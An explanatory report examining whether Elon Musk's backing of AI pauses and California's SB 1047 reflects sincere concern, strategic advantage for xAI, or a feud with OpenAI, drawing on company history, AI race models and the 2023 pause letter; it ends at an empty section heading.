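# Elon Musk and xAI's support for AI pauses and California's SB 1047

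## Musk, OpenAI and the founding of xAI

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded xAI, the AI company that makes the chatbot Grok. He has also supported proposals to slow or regulate AI development. In March 2023 he signed a public letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and in September 2026 he backed a call to slow development of the most advanced AI. All of these are forms of restraint, meaning any limit on AI development, whether voluntary or required by law.

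xAI trailed the leading developers throughout, and a company that is behind can gain when everyone has to stop, so people disagree about Musk's motives. One explanation is that he sincerely fears what advanced AI could do to humanity. Another is that he wants rivals held back so that xAI can catch up. A third is that he wants to hurt OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he helped found and later sued. These explanations are compatible, so evidence for one does not by itself count against the others.

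### Warnings before he had a lab

Musk began warning publicly about AI almost a decade before xAI was founded. On 24 October 2014, he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at both the national and the international level, according to a fuller transcript posted that week by CSER, a research centre on existential risk at the University of Cambridge.

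Three months later, Musk acted on this worry by donating $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (Galef, 2015), a young nonprofit that would publish the pause letter eight years later. Most of the money was for technical research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, according to CSER (2015), whose advisers included Musk. The rest was for work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

Musk had no AI lab of his own at the time, but he had inside knowledge of the industry. *Worries Musk* lists him as an early investor in DeepMind, the London lab that Google later bought.

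### OpenAI, 2015 to 2018

The idea for OpenAI came from Sam Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. A month later Altman set out a plan for the lab. He also proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

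OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman among its founders and Musk as a co-chair of the board. Musk had insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and had promised to cover whatever others did not. He gave far less. By OpenAI's count, Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million (Fortune, 2024). Musk himself puts his contribution at about $40 million, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against him.

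Musk was preoccupied with Google as a rival. In February 2016 he wrote to a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Two months later he explained that he had helped create OpenAI to keep the power of AI from falling to any one company or person. It is hard to separate competitiveness from fear in these messages. Someone who believes the danger lies partly in the wrong people developing powerful AI first has a reason to race as well as to warn, so sincere concern alone does not predict that he will hold his own lab back.

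Musk's best-known early appeal for regulation shows the same mixture. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI should be regulated in advance, because rules made after a disaster would come too late. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported his argument that if one company slows down alone, its shareholders will tell it that its competitor is moving faster, so regulators have to make "all the teams in the game" pause together. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) pointed out that Musk was himself co-chairman of OpenAI.

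When Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, called for a general pause in his speech to the governors, OpenAI was well behind Google and planning to expand. Three days before the speech, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had emailed Musk an estimate that Google's main AI group owned around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. The day after the email, Musk met Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and said that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

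A dispute over control followed within weeks. According to a timeline OpenAI published with the original emails (OpenAI, 2024), Musk and the other founders agreed that building artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), would take billions of dollars, and that only a for-profit company could raise the money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In a September 2017 email, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

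Sutskever and Brockman doubted that it would change. On 20 September they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and chose which emails to publish, so its commentary deserves some suspicion. The outline is reliable, however, because ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* gives the same account of the power struggle. It adds that the struggle ended with Altman as chief executive.

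In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. He wanted to fold it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he resigned in February, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero unless it changed dramatically. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, then the most capable model, in March 2023.

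### Why the dates matter

xAI did not exist before March 2023, so a wish to slow its rivals cannot explain anything Musk said before then. His feud with OpenAI cannot explain his early record either, because the fight over control began only in the late summer of 2017. Even in its lawsuit, OpenAI describes his exit as "relatively amicable" and quotes him praising one of its coding tools some years later.

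Rivalry with Google could explain the speech to the governors, at least in part. It is a weak explanation of the 2014 warning and the January 2015 gift, which both came before Altman's first email about a lab. The clearest evidence of sincere concern is therefore limited to some speeches and $10 million from a very rich man. That is enough to establish that Musk was worried before the worry could benefit any company of his. The early record does not show whether it still motivated him in 2023, when he had acquired other reasons to want a pause.

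### xAI and its changes of form

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated the new company in Nevada in March 2023, days before Musk publicly backed the pause letter. Musk did not announce it until 12 July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) described a founding team of twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. The company's safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of existential danger from AI. On the day of the launch, Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member and co-founder of the rival startup Inflection AI, suggested a strategic motive, saying he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a pause while accelerating his own effort.

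On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, shows that Musk controlled the companies on both sides of both deals. The second deal reportedly valued xAI at about $250 billion, while OpenAI's most recent valuation by May 2026 was $852 billion, according to *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

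SpaceX's AI unit took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Musk said this in a reply to a user on X and gave no date for the change (Constantin 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). The unit's own account kept the name SpaceXAI, and the unit did not immediately answer a request for comment.

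That episode illustrates the difference between a public post by Musk and a company position, which matters throughout this record. A company takes a position when it signs an agreement, files a lawsuit, lobbies a legislature or publishes a policy. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82% of SpaceX's votes after the offering, so he has the power to turn his posts into company positions. Lack of authority therefore does not explain why his company takes no matching action when he calls for restraint.

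### Where xAI stood

The leader in AI is the developer with the most capable models, and a laggard is one that is behind but still competing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that one or two labs held the top of its index of model quality for most of the period since late 2022. Users, computing power and revenue matter too, because they affect whether a laggard can catch up and what it would lose by stopping.

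xAI started with no model of its own. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, for roughly a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between September 2024 and June 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set every new record on the reasoning-model trend that Epoch AI tracks. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the index, against 148.8 for OpenAI's month-old o3-pro. The error margins overlap, and with the frontier rising by 14 points a year, the gap amounted to about one month of progress, down from nearly a year at its widest. By May 2026 Grok was again about five months behind OpenAI's newest model, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX as long stuck in the second tier until August 2026.

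The other measures are harder to compare. OpenAI's finance chief published its revenue and computing capacity for all three years, and Fortune (2026) reported them. xAI disclosed much less before SpaceX's prospectus. The figure for xAI's 2024 revenue is an outside estimate from Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. The figures for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, come from OpenAI's counterclaims and from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 such systems.

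| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue (annualised) | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| xAI revenue | no figure | about $100 million (annualised) | $3.2 billion, including X |
| OpenAI computing capacity | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | about 1.9 gigawatts |
| xAI's Colossus | not yet built | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips, 0.3 gigawatts (March) |
| Grok users per month | no figure | no figure | 89 million (December) |

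xAI did far better on computing power than on any other measure. In 2023 it had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia chips. By March 2025 Colossus was the leading AI supercomputer in the survey, with hardware worth $7 billion. But the survey ranked single systems, and xAI did not have the most computing power overall, since OpenAI's total capacity in 2024 was already twice the power Colossus drew in March 2025.

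xAI had far fewer users to serve with that machine. By early 2025, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of free users every week. Grok's figure of 89 million counts monthly users, which is a looser standard, and includes people who used Grok's features inside X. In Ostrovsky's comparison, under 1% of Grok users had a subscription, against roughly 6% of ChatGPT users.

The merger with X makes xAI's revenue its most misleading figure, because the $3.2 billion for 2025 covers the whole social network. Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, citing the prospectus, reported that subscriptions to Grok and X together brought in about $365 million, under 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that much of xAI's income came from Musk's other businesses. The AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion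 on capital investments, about four times its revenue.

xAI was thus a laggard in all three years, but of a changing kind, and the price of restraint changed with it. A six-month halt in the spring of 2023 would have cost Musk almost nothing, since he had a new company with no model to sell. By 2025 a halt would have left one of the world's most expensive computing clusters without its main purpose, and with very little other income to pay for it.

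## What race theories predict about leaders and laggards

A halt in AI development helps a laggard catch up if only the leader has to stop, but if everyone has to stop, the laggard stays behind and may lose a chance to overtake. Formal models of technology races make this more precise. Most of them describe how much risk a developer will take, and few include the option of campaigning for a rule, so applying them to Musk takes some extra reasoning. Doing so is still useful because it shows that a sincerely worried developer might also do some things that look hypocritical, such as racing while asking others to slow down.

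### How the size of a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends directly on the winner's precautions and not on those of the other teams.

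A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard, because that is the most likely its own AI could be to succeed. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, and it can choose total safety once its lead is as large as the enmity.

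With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity drops to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the lead then shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

In this model, a halt intended to improve safety could reduce it. If the halt stops the leader and ends when the laggard catches up, the lead falls to zero and the leader then takes no precautions. The halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but the model leaves that out.

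Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster when capabilities are public. If enmity is 1 and capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. Musk added a team by founding xAI, which counts somewhat against the sincerity of his concern, unless he thought the existing teams were so untrustworthy that another was worth the added competitive pressure.

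Enmity is the part of the model closest to the feud, but it fits badly because every team has the same enmity towards every other team, while the feud is hostility towards one company. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph, but do not analyse them. The model also uses the same variable, e, for dislike of a rival and for a belief that the rival would misuse its victory. Musk may have felt both when he wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news.

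### Why a worried developer may still race

Real developers repeatedly choose how careful to be, and they react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race. In each round, a developer plays SAFE, which reduces its payoff and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which avoids that reduction and moves it faster, for example at speed 1.5. Developers share a modest benefit every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk.

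Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move.

When the prize is near and large, two thresholds for p matter. Two SAFE developers split the prize, as do two UNSAFE ones, but the UNSAFE pair finishes sooner. It therefore earns s times as much per round, where s is now the UNSAFE speed, and keeps the prize with probability 1 − p. This makes both developers better off if both are SAFE when p is above 1 − 1/s. But because an UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one takes the whole prize, safe play spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

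Han and colleagues call the range between those values the dilemma zone. There, UNSAFE play takes over even though everyone would be better off if all played SAFE, so a rule that restrains everyone helps. Below 0.33, the same rule would do harm because the speed is worth the risk. Adding more developers widens the dilemma zone. When the prize is far away, however, the population can end up more cautious than is good for it.

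A developer in the dilemma zone can sincerely want an enforceable restraint and still cut corners until it gets one. Musk made much the same argument to the governors in 2017. xAI's racing is therefore weak evidence against his sincerity.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much a single developer would achieve by holding back, using a model of three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to that best level would lower it to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the common rule's benefit.

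Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures. The comparison only partly supports Musk's old argument. A common rule is far better than acting alone, but the 18-point cut in the chance of catastrophe from acting alone is still large. An owner who believed roughly these numbers would have a reason to slow his own lab without waiting for the others.

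### When the leader pauses and the follower does not

Those three labs start at the same level, as do the developers in Han's model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to xAI's position, because one of its two firms can be behind the other and both can pause. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, wrote the paper in response to the September 2026 call to slow down.

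Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than a firm's full speed. While the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

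Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader races to a distance it chooses and then pauses until safety knowledge or the rival reaches it. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together as fast as safety knowledge does.

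The effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is, determines which pattern can last. The two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. With these values, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below 0.5. If it is above 1, pacing is stable and racing is not.

In between, both patterns are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that expects its rival to race forever earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down and waits.

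In the pacing pattern, the follower never stops while it is behind. Only the most capable AI creates danger in the model, so the follower can improve its products without adding to the risk. A laggard that asks the leader to pause while it keeps racing is therefore following the safest arrangement available. Its sincerity comes into question only when it catches up, because if it then intends to keep racing, it has talked the leader into giving away its lead. For xAI, the relevant date is July 2025, when Grok 4 came within about a month of the frontier.

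The model's assumption that only the most capable AI is dangerous understates the risk from laggards, though. A weaker AI system with poor safeguards can also do harm, so racing to catch up is riskier in practice than in the model, especially for a company that skimps on precautions.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its internal progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models. In Armstrong's model, however, openness raises the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everyone knows everyone's. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not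 to catch a rival that breaks an agreement. AI companies watch and respond to each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide. A sincere supporter of restraint should therefore favour disclosure, including at his own company.

The leader may also pause while a laggard races on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome "Subversion". The paper models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard races because it values a small chance of overtaking more than it fears catastrophe. Both are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. The paper is about states rather than companies, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life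 Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Still, a suspicious reader would expect xAI to act like the laggard and keep racing while the leader paused.

### An experiment on falling behind

These predictions are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave when they fall behind in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race that Han had modelled. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

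Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Once five rounds had passed, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, so the prize was worth far more than the earnings from the rounds.

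Only the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was highest for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and half as high for one who had chosen it half the time. Players saw each other's choices and positions after every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and the two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either. In the 10% group, added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

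The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice. In the two fullest statistical models, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80% to 90%.

The evidence about rank is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. When the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the model, the p-value rose to 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. In the simpler models, which average over what had just happened, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose Unsafe. One likely reason is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. The title therefore claims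 more than the data support.

Even a strong result would have limited bearing on Musk, because cutting corners is a different choice from backing a rule that binds everyone, and the participants had no rule to propose or vote on. A laggard might race harder and also campaign to halt the leader, since both would help it catch up. Or it might race because being cautious alone would leave it further behind, and support a common rule for the same reason. So the experiment is weak evidence that xAI will be less cautious while it is behind, and no evidence that being behind makes it more or less likely to support regulation.

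### What a laggard gains from a halt

A laggard could have reason to support or oppose restraint. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and the laggard's is 70, and each gains 5 points a month. The laggard is then six months behind.

If a rule stops all work above 100 for six months, the leader stays at 100 and the laggard catches up. If a rule freezes both companies, the gap stays at 30. A third kind of rule could impose a safety duty that costs each company 1 unit a month. Suppose the leader's monthly budget is 50 units and the laggard's is 10, and each company's progress falls in proportion to the budget it loses. The leader's monthly gain then falls by 2%, from 5 points to 4.9, and the laggard's falls by 10%, from 5 points to 4.5.

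| Rule in force for six months | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Halt on work above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Freeze on both | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Fixed compliance cost for both | 129.4 | 97 | 32.4 |

Race theories predict that a laggard will welcome a rule that in practice stops only the leader, but resist a freeze that keeps it behind.

However, the resistance depends on the laggard's prospects. In the example, the gap is 30 points with or without the freeze, so the freeze doesn't affect the laggard's rank. If the laggard instead gained 8 points a month while the leader gained 5, the gap would shrink to 12 in six months without a freeze but stay at 30 with one. Laggards who are catching up, or think they are, therefore have the most to lose from a freeze, and xAI was in that position in the run-up to Grok 4.

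In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival has about 22%. If a halt stops only the leader until the rivals catch up, each lab has a one-in-three chance, a gain of about 11 percentage points for each laggard. Delaying all three labs equally doesn't change their chances of winning, though they all gain if the delay makes catastrophe less likely.

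The example probably exaggerates how fast a laggard catches up, because it assumes that the laggard makes progress on its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, models rival countries. In its main case, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the diffusion of the leader's advances, and it has less and less left to learn once the leader stops. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. A halt is therefore most valuable to a laggard that is short of time but well supplied with chips. That description fits xAI better in 2025, when it had Colossus, than in the spring of 2023.

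Compliance costs matter less for xAI than its small revenue suggests. A duty costing $10 million a year would have taken about 10% of xAI's estimated revenue in 2024, and well under 1% of OpenAI's. But xAI relied on its investors' money, and $10 million is less than a thousandth of the capital spending of SpaceX's AI segment in 2025. Fixed costs could deter a small startup, but a strict rule would hurt xAI mainly by delaying its work.

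### Backing a rule to hurt a competitor

A company may support a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this tactic, known as raising rivals' costs, in a 1983 article of that name. The company can profit even if the rule costs it money, as long as the rule weakens competitors enough for the company to win customers or charge higher prices. Unlike a price war, the tactic does not require a period of losses, and it can work even if the competitors stay in business.

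People usually suspect leaders of doing this, because leaders can best afford lawyers and auditors. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the September 2026 call warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. A laggard can use the tactic only if the burden grows with capability or size, as when a rule applies only above a threshold the laggard has not reached. The suspicion about Musk therefore depends on where a rule sets its threshold and how close xAI was to it at the time.

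Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with selfish and principled motives end up supporting the same regulation. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists argued publicly for the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but Musk could be both at once. We can tell the two motives apart by how someone reacts when the terms change. A Baptist would like a Sunday law even better if the police also enforced it against bootleggers, but a bootlegger would no longer want it.

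### Telling the explanations apart

Some of Musk's conduct is a poor test of the three explanations because all of them predict it. One example is his support for the pause letter, which set its limit at GPT-4. The pause would have stopped the leader, which was OpenAI, and a sincerely worried person would have signed too. Another example is his racing at xAI, since Han's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both show why someone who wants general restraint might not slow down alone.

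xAI is better judged by whether it took inexpensive precautions than by whether it slowed down. A company may be unable to slow down alone, but it can still publish a safety policy, test models before release and let outsiders examine them, all of which cost little next to a data centre. If xAI neglected these precautions while Musk called for restraint, competitive pressure would be a poor excuse.

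The best evidence is an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not accept the sacrifice it requires. Musk's support for a halt in early 2023 required too little sacrifice to qualify. Support for a rule that would have bound xAI when it was close to the frontier would reveal much more, but only if he expected the rule to pass and be enforced, since he would give up little by endorsing a bill he expected to fail.

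The predictions in the table below are tendencies. A sincere person can oppose a bill because he thinks it is badly written, for instance, so a pattern over several years is better evidence than any one decision.

| | Sincere concern | Strategic slowing | Feud with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of restraint backed | Binding rules for every frontier developer, with disclosure and enforcement | Halts or duties above a threshold that rivals have reached and xAI has not | Whatever hurts OpenAI most, including lawsuits that would not slow AI in general |
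| Conduct at home | May race, but takes precautions that cost little and discloses its own risks | Races, and takes only the precautions that law or customers require | No clear prediction about xAI's own safety |
| Consistency over time | Follows his view of the danger, whatever xAI's rank | Strongest when xAI is far behind, weaker as it catches up | Follows the dispute, whatever xAI's rank |
| When the rule would bind xAI | Still supports it, or asks for changes that keep its main duties | Opposes it, or seeks an exemption or delay | Accepts it if OpenAI suffers more, and otherwise has no reason to back it |

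## The March 2023 pause letter

The pause letter was the first restraint on AI that Musk backed while he owned an AI company, and much of the suspicion about his motives starts with it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015, dated the letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the developers could not arrange that quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

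Other work on AI could continue, including selling existing systems and making them safer and more accurate. During the pause, developers and independent experts would agree on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. Those requests had no end date, so they would have applied to any company that grew large enough, including Musk's.

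The letter did not define "more powerful" or propose a method of verification. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained about the missing definition in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The organisers answered in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they did not propose a figure. Developers would have had to negotiate both the threshold and the inspections before anyone could check compliance, and those negotiations alone could have taken months.

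### Who organised it and who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in the drafting, and he laughed off the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition. If Tegmark is right, the choice of GPT-4 as the limit is not evidence of Musk's aims. Anyone who wanted to stop the frontier from advancing that month would have chosen the same model.

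Musk's money ties him to the institute less closely than first reported. Reuters initially called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, but corrected this to "a major donor". The institute says on its *Finances* page that Musk provided seed funding for its first grant programme, but that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is by far its largest donor. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values Buterin's 2021 gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency, more than sixty times what Musk gave in 2015. It also reports that the institute raised only about $625,000 in 2023 and drew on Buterin's gift for the rest of its spending. The institute therefore had no financial need to please Musk, and it now refuses donations from AI companies, including his.

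The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it made the news on 29 March, according to Kahn (2023) in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. It had 27,565 by 5 May and over 30,000 by September. The first lists contained some false names because someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to check signatures. The institute vouched for the prominent names at the top, where Musk's appeared.

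Some signatories worked in the AI industry. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which made image generators, and Connor Leahy ran a small lab called Conjecture. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the early names and nobody from OpenAI. Another signatory was The Anh Han, whose race models show when a common rule helps. Most signatories had no lagging AI company to protect, so the letter appealed to people who were simply worried.

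Some critics thought the letter warned of the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the harms came from concentrated power and a polluted information ecosystem rather than from AI that was too powerful. Others thought a pause was unworkable. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, called it "a terrible idea" that only governments could enforce, and said such enforcement would be anti-competitive. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, objected that the research would simply happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the matter a collective action problem and guessed that the organisers had meant to start a conversation.

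### A company older than the letter

The table below sets Musk's own AI work beside the progress of the letter.

| 2023 | Musk's AI work | The letter and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk and Birchall incorporate X.AI Corp. in Nevada | |
| Week of 13 March | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | | Date on the letter |
| 29 March | | The letter makes the news |
| 12 April | Press reports that Musk has bought 10,000 chips for Twitter | |
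| Mid-April | Press reports on the Nevada filing and on talks with investors | Altman says OpenAI is not training GPT-5 |
| 17 April | Musk announces "TruthGPT" on Fox News | |
| 16 June | | Musk says he never expected a pause |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI | |
| 22 September | | The six months run out |
| Early November | xAI introduces its first model | |

The most awkward fact for Musk is that his AI company was incorporated thirteen days before the date on the institute's letter. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported the incorporation in April, citing a Nevada state record that named him as director. The list of signatories describes him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and does not mention an AI company. OpenAI later used the letter against him in their legal fight, and he answered questions about it under oath in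 2026.

The chip purchase is weaker evidence. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* repeated a Business Insider report that Musk had recently bought about 10,000 GPUs for one of Twitter's data centres. Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) carried the same story on 12 April. The Financial Times instead linked a purchase of thousands of chips to the new startup, so the reports may describe the same order. None of them dates the purchase, and it could have come before or after he signed the letter. But Engadget also reported that Twitter had hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month earlier, so Musk was recruiting by early March.

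Musk's failure to list his role at X.AI counts modestly against him, though there is an innocent explanation. Incorporating a company takes little more than paperwork, and he may not yet have thought of X.AI as a lab. But Mostaque and Leahy signed as heads of AI companies, so the institute accepted signatures from developers, and Musk would have lost little by mentioning his. His signature would have been more persuasive if readers had known he was about to become a developer, because he could then have offered to accept the same limit.

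### Whether the pause would have bound xAI

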